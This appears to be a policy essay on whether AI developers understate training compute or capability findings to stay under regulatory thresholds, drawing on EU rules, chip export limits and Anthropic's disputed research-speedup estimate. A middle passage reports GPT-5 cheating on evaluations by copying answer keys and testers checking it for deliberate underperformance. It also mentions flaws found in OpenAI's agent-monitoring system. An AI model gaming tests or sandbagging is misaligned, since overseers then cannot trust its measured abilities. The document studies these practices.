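DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published enough about its V3 model to estimate its training compute by both methods. Training used 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. At 35 percent utilisation, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that wanted to lie about its compute would have to falsify both sets of figures so that they still agreed. Erben and colleagues list this comparison as one possible way to verify a declared figure, along with whistleblower protection and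 monitoring of large computing clusters.

Misreporting is much easier close to the threshold. If the true total is 1.2 × 10^25, a developer can get below 10^25 by reporting its utilisation as 29 percent instead of 35 percent. The European Commission also accepts estimates that the provider believes are within 30 percent, so a developer that reported 9.9 × 10^24 could be wrong by that much in good faith. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but afterwards the developer has logs and could give a much closer figure.

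### Who holds the records

Training a large model leaves records outside the developer's control. If the developer in the example rented its chips at $2 an hour, and each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, the records would compare with a false report as follows:

| Record | True figure | Figure that fits a report of 3,600 chips | Who else holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
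| Chips | 16,000 | 3,600 | the seller or cloud company |
| Cloud bill | $69 million | $16 million | the cloud company |
| Electricity | 48 million kWh | 11 million kWh | the data centre and its power supplier |
| Training logs | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | under 10^25 FLOP | nobody |

Under the Act, the Commission requests documents from the model provider, so it would normally see a cloud bill only if the model provider handed it over. Model providers must also document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which could serve as a cross-check. But Bertuzzi reported that the Commission's February list also gave low priority to the method for estimating energy use.

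The bigger difficulty is that chip, cloud and power records show how much computing a company did, but not which model it was for. Developers also use chips to serve customers and run experiments. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that only 40 percent of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models that companies release. On that assumption, a company that used 16,000 chips for its new model would have a total of 40,000. An outsider who knew only the total could not tell whether 16,000 or 3,600 chips had trained the model.

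The outside records are therefore most useful for clearing small developers, because a company that has never had enough chips to reach 10^25 can prove that it is below the threshold. For a large company, the important evidence is in its own logs and its staff's memories, which are less independent than French payroll records. The nearest equivalent to those payroll records in AI is an employee willing to come forward, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers.

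*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. This is persuasive for a lie that large, which would involve many people. But Volkswagen took a comparable risk with its diesel cars and wasn't caught for years.

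### Operations that may not count

A developer can also end up below the threshold by taking a favourable view of which operations belong to the model. The EU counts all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the main cases are:

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| the main training run and later fine-tuning by the same provider | tests of the finished model |
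| generating private training data with another model, including data the developer discards | generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| training any earlier models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | training a larger model that this one learned to imitate |
| | training helper models that score the main model's answers |
| | research that only taught the developer's staff something |

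The most important exception is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI, a research group, discusses it in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Meta used distillation to train the small and medium versions of its Llama 4 model. If the large model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the small one took a tenth of that, the small one would be at half the EU threshold, even though much of its ability came from the larger run.

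Counting the larger model's compute would create a different problem, since a model small enough to run on a phone could count as one of the most advanced in the world. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, took a middle course. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

Data that other models generate can also make a large difference. Producing it took about a quarter of the computing budget for the main training of Microsoft's phi-4, though Epoch AI describes phi-4 as an extreme case. The EU does not count the compute used to generate such data if it is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Helper models that score answers have also become important. OpenAI's researchers partly credited them for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International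 Mathematical Olympiad, but the compute used to train them does not count toward the threshold.

Who does the later training also matters. If the original provider trains its model further, every operation adds to the total, but an unrelated company that does so normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. Two companies could therefore together put more than 10^25 FLOP into a model without either having to notify the Commission. Officials would have to decide whether the second company was really acting for the first, much as British tax officials decide whether two hair salons are really one business. California's law includes compute from both the original training and later changes, which leaves less room for splitting training between companies to stay under the threshold.

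A developer that uses one of these exceptions openly is following the rules. Its notification must describe how it estimated its total training compute, so officials can challenge the method. But a developer that concludes it is below the threshold sends no notification, so its reasoning gets less scrutiny.

### Using less compute

A developer can also train a smaller model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in an AI policy newsletter, argues that this makes compute an unusually bad basis for a threshold. Banks generally want to grow, so staying under an asset threshold conflicts with their goals. Compute is a cost that developers already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

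A threshold gives developers an extra reason to limit training compute, but that reason is probably weak for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6 times a year. A company that stayed at 10^25 FLOP to avoid some testing and paperwork would fall behind its rivals in training compute by that factor every year.

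The incentive to stay below the threshold should be stronger for a smaller developer that plans a run of, say, 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and strongest if it intends to release the model as free and open source. Providers of such models are exempt from several of the EU's documentation duties, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. An open-source developer that crosses the threshold therefore takes on those documentation duties and the systemic-risk duties at once.

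Governments can also raise a threshold so that a developer falls below it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The European Commission can change the figure without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models looked set to pass the present threshold within months.

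### Do models cluster below 10^25?

If developers were limiting training compute to stay under the 10^25 threshold, models should bunch just below it, but there are too few public data to show this reliably. Epoch AI's database of notable models had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 models from 2023. Those 44 ranged from small research models to the very largest, so only a few would have been close to any one threshold. By comparison, Dharmapala needed more than a thousand filings near the $75 million line to detect a modest excess of American companies below it.

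Many of the figures are also outsiders' estimates. Suppose ten developers each stopped at 9 × 10^24, and outsiders' estimates are within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time. On average, about four of the ten would appear to be above the threshold, and the estimates for the rest would be spread widely below it, so the spike would disappear.

The database is also more likely to miss models below the threshold than models above it. To be included, a model must be widely used, highly cited, costly, historically significant or the best of its kind. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them met these criteria. If a developer kept a model small to avoid attention, the database might not include it.

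The Commission's records have a similar gap, because only providers above 10^25 FLOP have to notify it. It could ask other providers for their technical documentation, which has to state the training compute, but open-source developers below the threshold don't have to write any.

Many developers have crossed the threshold. According to Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. They forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and their median forecast for 10^26 is 81. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 under different assumptions about investment.

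This growth suggests that the threshold has not stopped the industry from building larger models. It is weaker evidence about whether a few developers kept their models below the threshold. The first 30 models came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so their developers had little reason to stay under it. Kumar and Manning also warn that their forecast may be too high if the rules discourage developers from releasing models above the threshold.

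### Chips built to fit the export rules

The AI industry's clearest case of designing products to stay under a limit involves chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a similarly modified version of the H100, called the H800.

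Nvidia openly slowed the connection between A800 chips and said that the A800 met the government's test. It did not need to misreport anything, and a false specification would have been easy to expose because any buyer can measure a chip. But the slower connection only partly reduced the chip's usefulness for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had also slowed in this way.

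In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed and set new ones on total processing performance and on performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20:

| Measure | H20 | Relevant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Performance per square millimetre | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, scored 4,707 on total processing performance, just under the 4,800 limit for such cards. Two chips are very unlikely to land this close to their limits by coincidence.

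The H20 was far slower than the H100 at training, so the new limits constrained what China could buy. But it had faster memory, which helps in running a finished model, and the rules set no limit on memory speed.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, she would restrict the new chip the next day. But the government did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025, and Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold stock. That summer the government reversed course and agreed to license the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

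Measuring training compute accurately wouldn't by itself prevent developers from avoiding a threshold. The A800's connection speed was undisputed, but it turned out to be a poor measure of what the government cared about. However, a chip designer can lower one specification and leave the rest of the chip alone, so it has more control over that specification than a developer has over the compute it needs.

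### Does compute still track danger?

The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as training compute, data and model size increase together. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that developers can estimate compute before training and that others can verify it afterwards. Large training runs are also expensive, so a threshold exempts universities and small companies. The article acknowledges that compute is an imprecise measure of harm and recommends using it only to decide which models need further scrutiny.

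Transformer argues for such a filter because testing a model for dangerous abilities is slow and costly. Without a threshold, regulators would have to require these tests for thousands of models that almost certainly lack such abilities, and the startups that build them would suffer most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

The main objection is that developers now get much of a model's ability from work that adds little to the training-compute total. The strongest example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more training compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for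 longer when it answers, which uses no training compute. Access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment has a similar effect.

A compute threshold can miss highly capable models. Bommasani and colleagues listed DeepSeek's R1 among the most capable models in the world in March 2025, but it was trained with less than half the compute of the EU threshold. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 reasoning training, which took roughly a fifth as much compute as V3's main training run. Together, the two took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

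Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. The law review article cites an estimate that better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could use about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to find the most advanced models, better methods make a fixed threshold too low, because a growing number of ordinary models pass it. The Commission has adopted this aim, and in its guidelines it treats "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises with the state of the art. Erben and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to catch the top 10 to 20 models. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

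If a threshold is meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, a fixed one becomes too high as training methods improve, because developers can reach that ability with less compute. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. Raising the threshold to keep pace with the leading developers would release such models from scrutiny just as more companies learned to build them. *Hyperdimensional* argues against compute thresholds altogether on similar grounds, saying that smaller companies will soon reach the same abilities with less compute. *Transformer* leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall over time.

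Epoch AI still expects the most capable models to come from the largest computing budgets, and it suggests combining compute with tests of what a model can do. The EU's rules allow for this, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold. To use that power well, the Commission needs evidence about a model's abilities, much of which comes from tests that the developer designs and runs.

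## Do AI developers' own capability findings stop short of the line?

Engineers can count the operations in a training run, but a finding about what a model can do depends on the developer's judgement at almost every step. Even so, developers have declared that their models crossed several capability thresholds, sometimes before they were sure. The main case for concern is Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its own research. An outside evaluator that saw the company's private figures concluded that it understated the effect.

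### Where judgement enters

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so the developer picks substitute questions or tasks. If they are too hard, a dangerous model looks weak, and if they are too easy, models soon solve nearly all of them and the test can't separate a model near the threshold from one far beyond it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the second problem when it estimated how long a task Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR gave no precise figure for the model.

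Scores also depend on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's best performance. They can write better instructions, add software tools, allow more attempts and switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse. There is always more to try, so somebody has to decide when to stop. The model may also underperform on purpose. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to search GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and judged this unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results, so part of the evidence that the tests were fair came from the developer.

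The same search found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which complicates scoring. If a model finds the answer key and copies it, counting that as a success exaggerates its skill at the task, but counting it as a failure may understate the skill, because the model might have solved the task without cheating.

Next, someone has to interpret the threshold's wording. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If "fully" is taken literally, a model that could do nine-tenths of the job fell below the threshold, even though it might greatly speed up research.

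Developers also decide when a new model needs a full assessment. Anthropic's 2024 policy required one when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or after six months' worth of later improvements. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, and the adjustment is an estimate. The question of when to assess also applies to models that a company never releases, because staff may already be using them to build the next generation.

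### A score just below the line

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50 percent, and a model solves 46. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one set of tasks to another, is:

√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 points

A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 56. A developer that goes by its best estimate would say the model is below the threshold, but one that treats the threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out would need a score of 40 or less to reach the same conclusion. Marking four borderline answers differently would also have raised the score to 50.

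Suppose the model's true ability is exactly 50 percent. The developer writes several equally defensible versions of the test, each with 100 new tasks, and reports only the lowest score.

| Versions run | Average of the lowest score | Chance that the lowest score is below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 84% |
| 5 | 44% | 95% |
| 10 | 42% | over 99% |

A model whose true ability is above the line can pass in the same way. If that ability is 55 percent, the model will score below 50 on a single test about 13 percent of the time, but its lowest score on three tests will be below 50 35 percent of the time. No score is falsified, and readers cannot tell from a published 46 whether the developer ran one version or ten. Averaging three versions would remove the bias from picking the lowest score and cut the standard error to about 3 points.

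This can happen even without running extra versions. A team that gets an unwelcome 54 may check the test for faulty tasks and fix the ones it finds. A team that gets 46 has less reason to look. Each correction may be right, but the final scores will still be too low on average.

When a threshold covers several tests, a developer may be able to pass without improving any model. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) is about a regulator that sees only a model's answers and wants licence terms that attract compliant companies and deter the others. The researchers prove that such terms can exist only if any random mixture of two failing results also fails. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 50 or more on either a virology test or a hacking test. One model scores 70 and 20, and another scores 20 and 70. A service that sends each question to one of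 them at random would average 45 on both tests and pass, although each model fails on its own. The proof assumes that companies know how their models will perform and act only on expected profit. The paper's experiments concerned fairness and unreliable shortcuts in models, not dangerous abilities.

### Thresholds that developers have declared crossed

In 2025, developers first declared that their models might have crossed a capability threshold. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and protections against misuse, which it called AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said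 it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies acted on the upper end of what their models might be able to do.

OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release.

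*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports the rating. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken it over. The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

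The declarations show that developers don't always stop short of a threshold. But the rating for GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence about borderline cases, since a model that succeeds every time where its predecessor always failed is probably not close to the threshold. Bunching, if it exists, would involve models whose results a developer could reasonably interpret as either above or below the threshold.

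Companies may also gain from declaring a threshold crossed, because a model that finds security flaws or speeds up research is valuable to customers and investors. A fiftieth employee doesn't attract customers to a French firm, so the growers who want cannabis flower to test above 20 percent THC are a closer comparison than the employers who declare 49 workers. A developer therefore has to weigh the cost of safeguards against the appeal of a powerful product. The balance may differ between dangers, since few customers want to buy a model for its skill at making biological weapons.

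### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Outsiders have looked most closely at whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it is, models could become dangerous faster than developers can improve their safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in May but did not think the report adequately supported it. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing and lack of detail of its questions. It said its own research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that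 one respondent never directly answered the key question and that much of the evidence was not public.

Anthropic updated the threshold in a policy that took effect that July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

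The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

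METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July could plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How firm is the figure of two?

METR made its own estimate of the speed-up between August and October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

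Much of the published evidence comes from a combined score on many benchmarks. The estimate changes with the choices an analyst makes:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable assumptions about the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
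| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Before adding Anthropic's latest internal models | about 1.7 times |

The 1.7 comes from one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its models, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. By contrast, in informal polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

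With a range this wide, an honest analyst could have ended up on either side of two. The wording of the claim matters as well. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October. If overall progress had doubled, AI's share would have made it 1.8 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). On that comparison, a factor of 1.8 is still "not yet" two. But as Cotra describes the threshold, it depends on overall progress and AI need only be a plausible cause, so the same figures reach it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

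Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Expected progress is enough under the policy, so the declaration was genuine, but it left open whether the models METR had reviewed had already met the threshold.

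Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

Anthropic had reasons to want a higher figure and reasons to want a lower one. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, which made evidence of rapid acceleration awkward. But a company about to sell shares may want investors to know that its AI is speeding up its research. The August statement presented an estimate close to the line as clearly below it, the kind of error one would expect if Anthropic preferred to be below. However, Anthropic gave METR the private figures that exposed the difference, and it declared the threshold crossed less than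 three months later.

### A dispute over what the rule requires

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's framework required at that level. California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

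OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards applied only to models with both high hacking ability and the ability to work independently over long periods, and that the framework's wording on this was ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range independence, so it relied on indirect tests and judged from them that the model fell short. OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and chosen the tests used to decide whether it applied.

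### Why nobody can run the usual test for bunching

McCrary's density test needs many cases measured on one scale, and capability findings don't provide them. A handful of companies each produce a few leading models a year. If someone collected 20 findings within five points of a threshold, about ten would be below it with no bias. If developers had understated a third of the other ten to bring them below the threshold, about 13 would be below, but chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in eight.

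Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automating research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the new definitions were more detailed. That is an improvement, but it means the February and August findings don't measure the same thing. Colombia's purchasing thresholds also change every January, but every contract there has a value in pesos, so researchers could follow the spike from one year to the next.

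Developers also don't publish every score. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran only a few tests of its own in the ten working days it had access to the model. Outsiders who read the resulting summary can't tell how many versions of a test the developer ran or which it discarded.

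When a capability finding turns out to be too low, that alone doesn't show whether the error was honest or motivated. Testers can easily miss an ability that a model has, but they rarely find one that it lacks, unless the model cheats or has seen the answers in training. Honest errors will therefore tend towards "not dangerous", as motivated ones do. In French headcounts, by contrast, random errors should make firms look too large about as often as too small.

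Internal records don't always show intent either. Investigators read Boeing's emails and test notes about MCAS but did not show that the engineers who rated it believed the rating was wrong. A team that stops improving its prompts at a score of 46 percent leaves much the same record whether it ran out of time or wanted to stay below the threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators could catch both kinds of error, if they see enough and can report what they find. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive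 findings. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own agreements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The Gujarat reform, which made factory audits more honest, offers a comparison:

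| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | the factory | the researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | the factory | a central fund | METR, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
| Who receives the findings | the regulator | the regulator | the public, after any redactions |
| Who repeats the work | nobody | engineering colleges, for a fifth of visits | nobody |

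METR most resembles the reformed system in its funding. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, and METR's *Updates* reported in August that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Because METR does not need Anthropic's fees, it has less reason to please the company than Gujarat auditors had to please the factories that paid them. But it needs access, which only Anthropic can give, and during the November assessment Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

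Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this dependence means METR is not a real check on the company. The article appeared in September, after Amodei proposed embedding evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time and that METR has too few staff. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit the company.

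The comparison with banks is weak because, as Gyges points out, a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. But METR's record doesn't look like that of a captive evaluator. It disputed Anthropic's evidence in May and its wording in November. In October it also published weaknesses that a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. It is unclear whether companies will keep giving access to evaluators who report such problems.

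Redaction is the greater difficulty so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, Anthropic could not hide METR's main conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The difference probably comes from what METR had seen. The October review drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on training data and unreleased models' scores.

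Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger the threshold exists to limit. McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss, and METR was allowed to say when a conclusion depended on something hidden. METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

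Outsiders cannot repeat METR's analysis the way the colleges repeated audit visits in Gujarat, because Anthropic keeps the evidence behind it. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not test them itself and based its estimate of their abilities on scores that Anthropic supplied.
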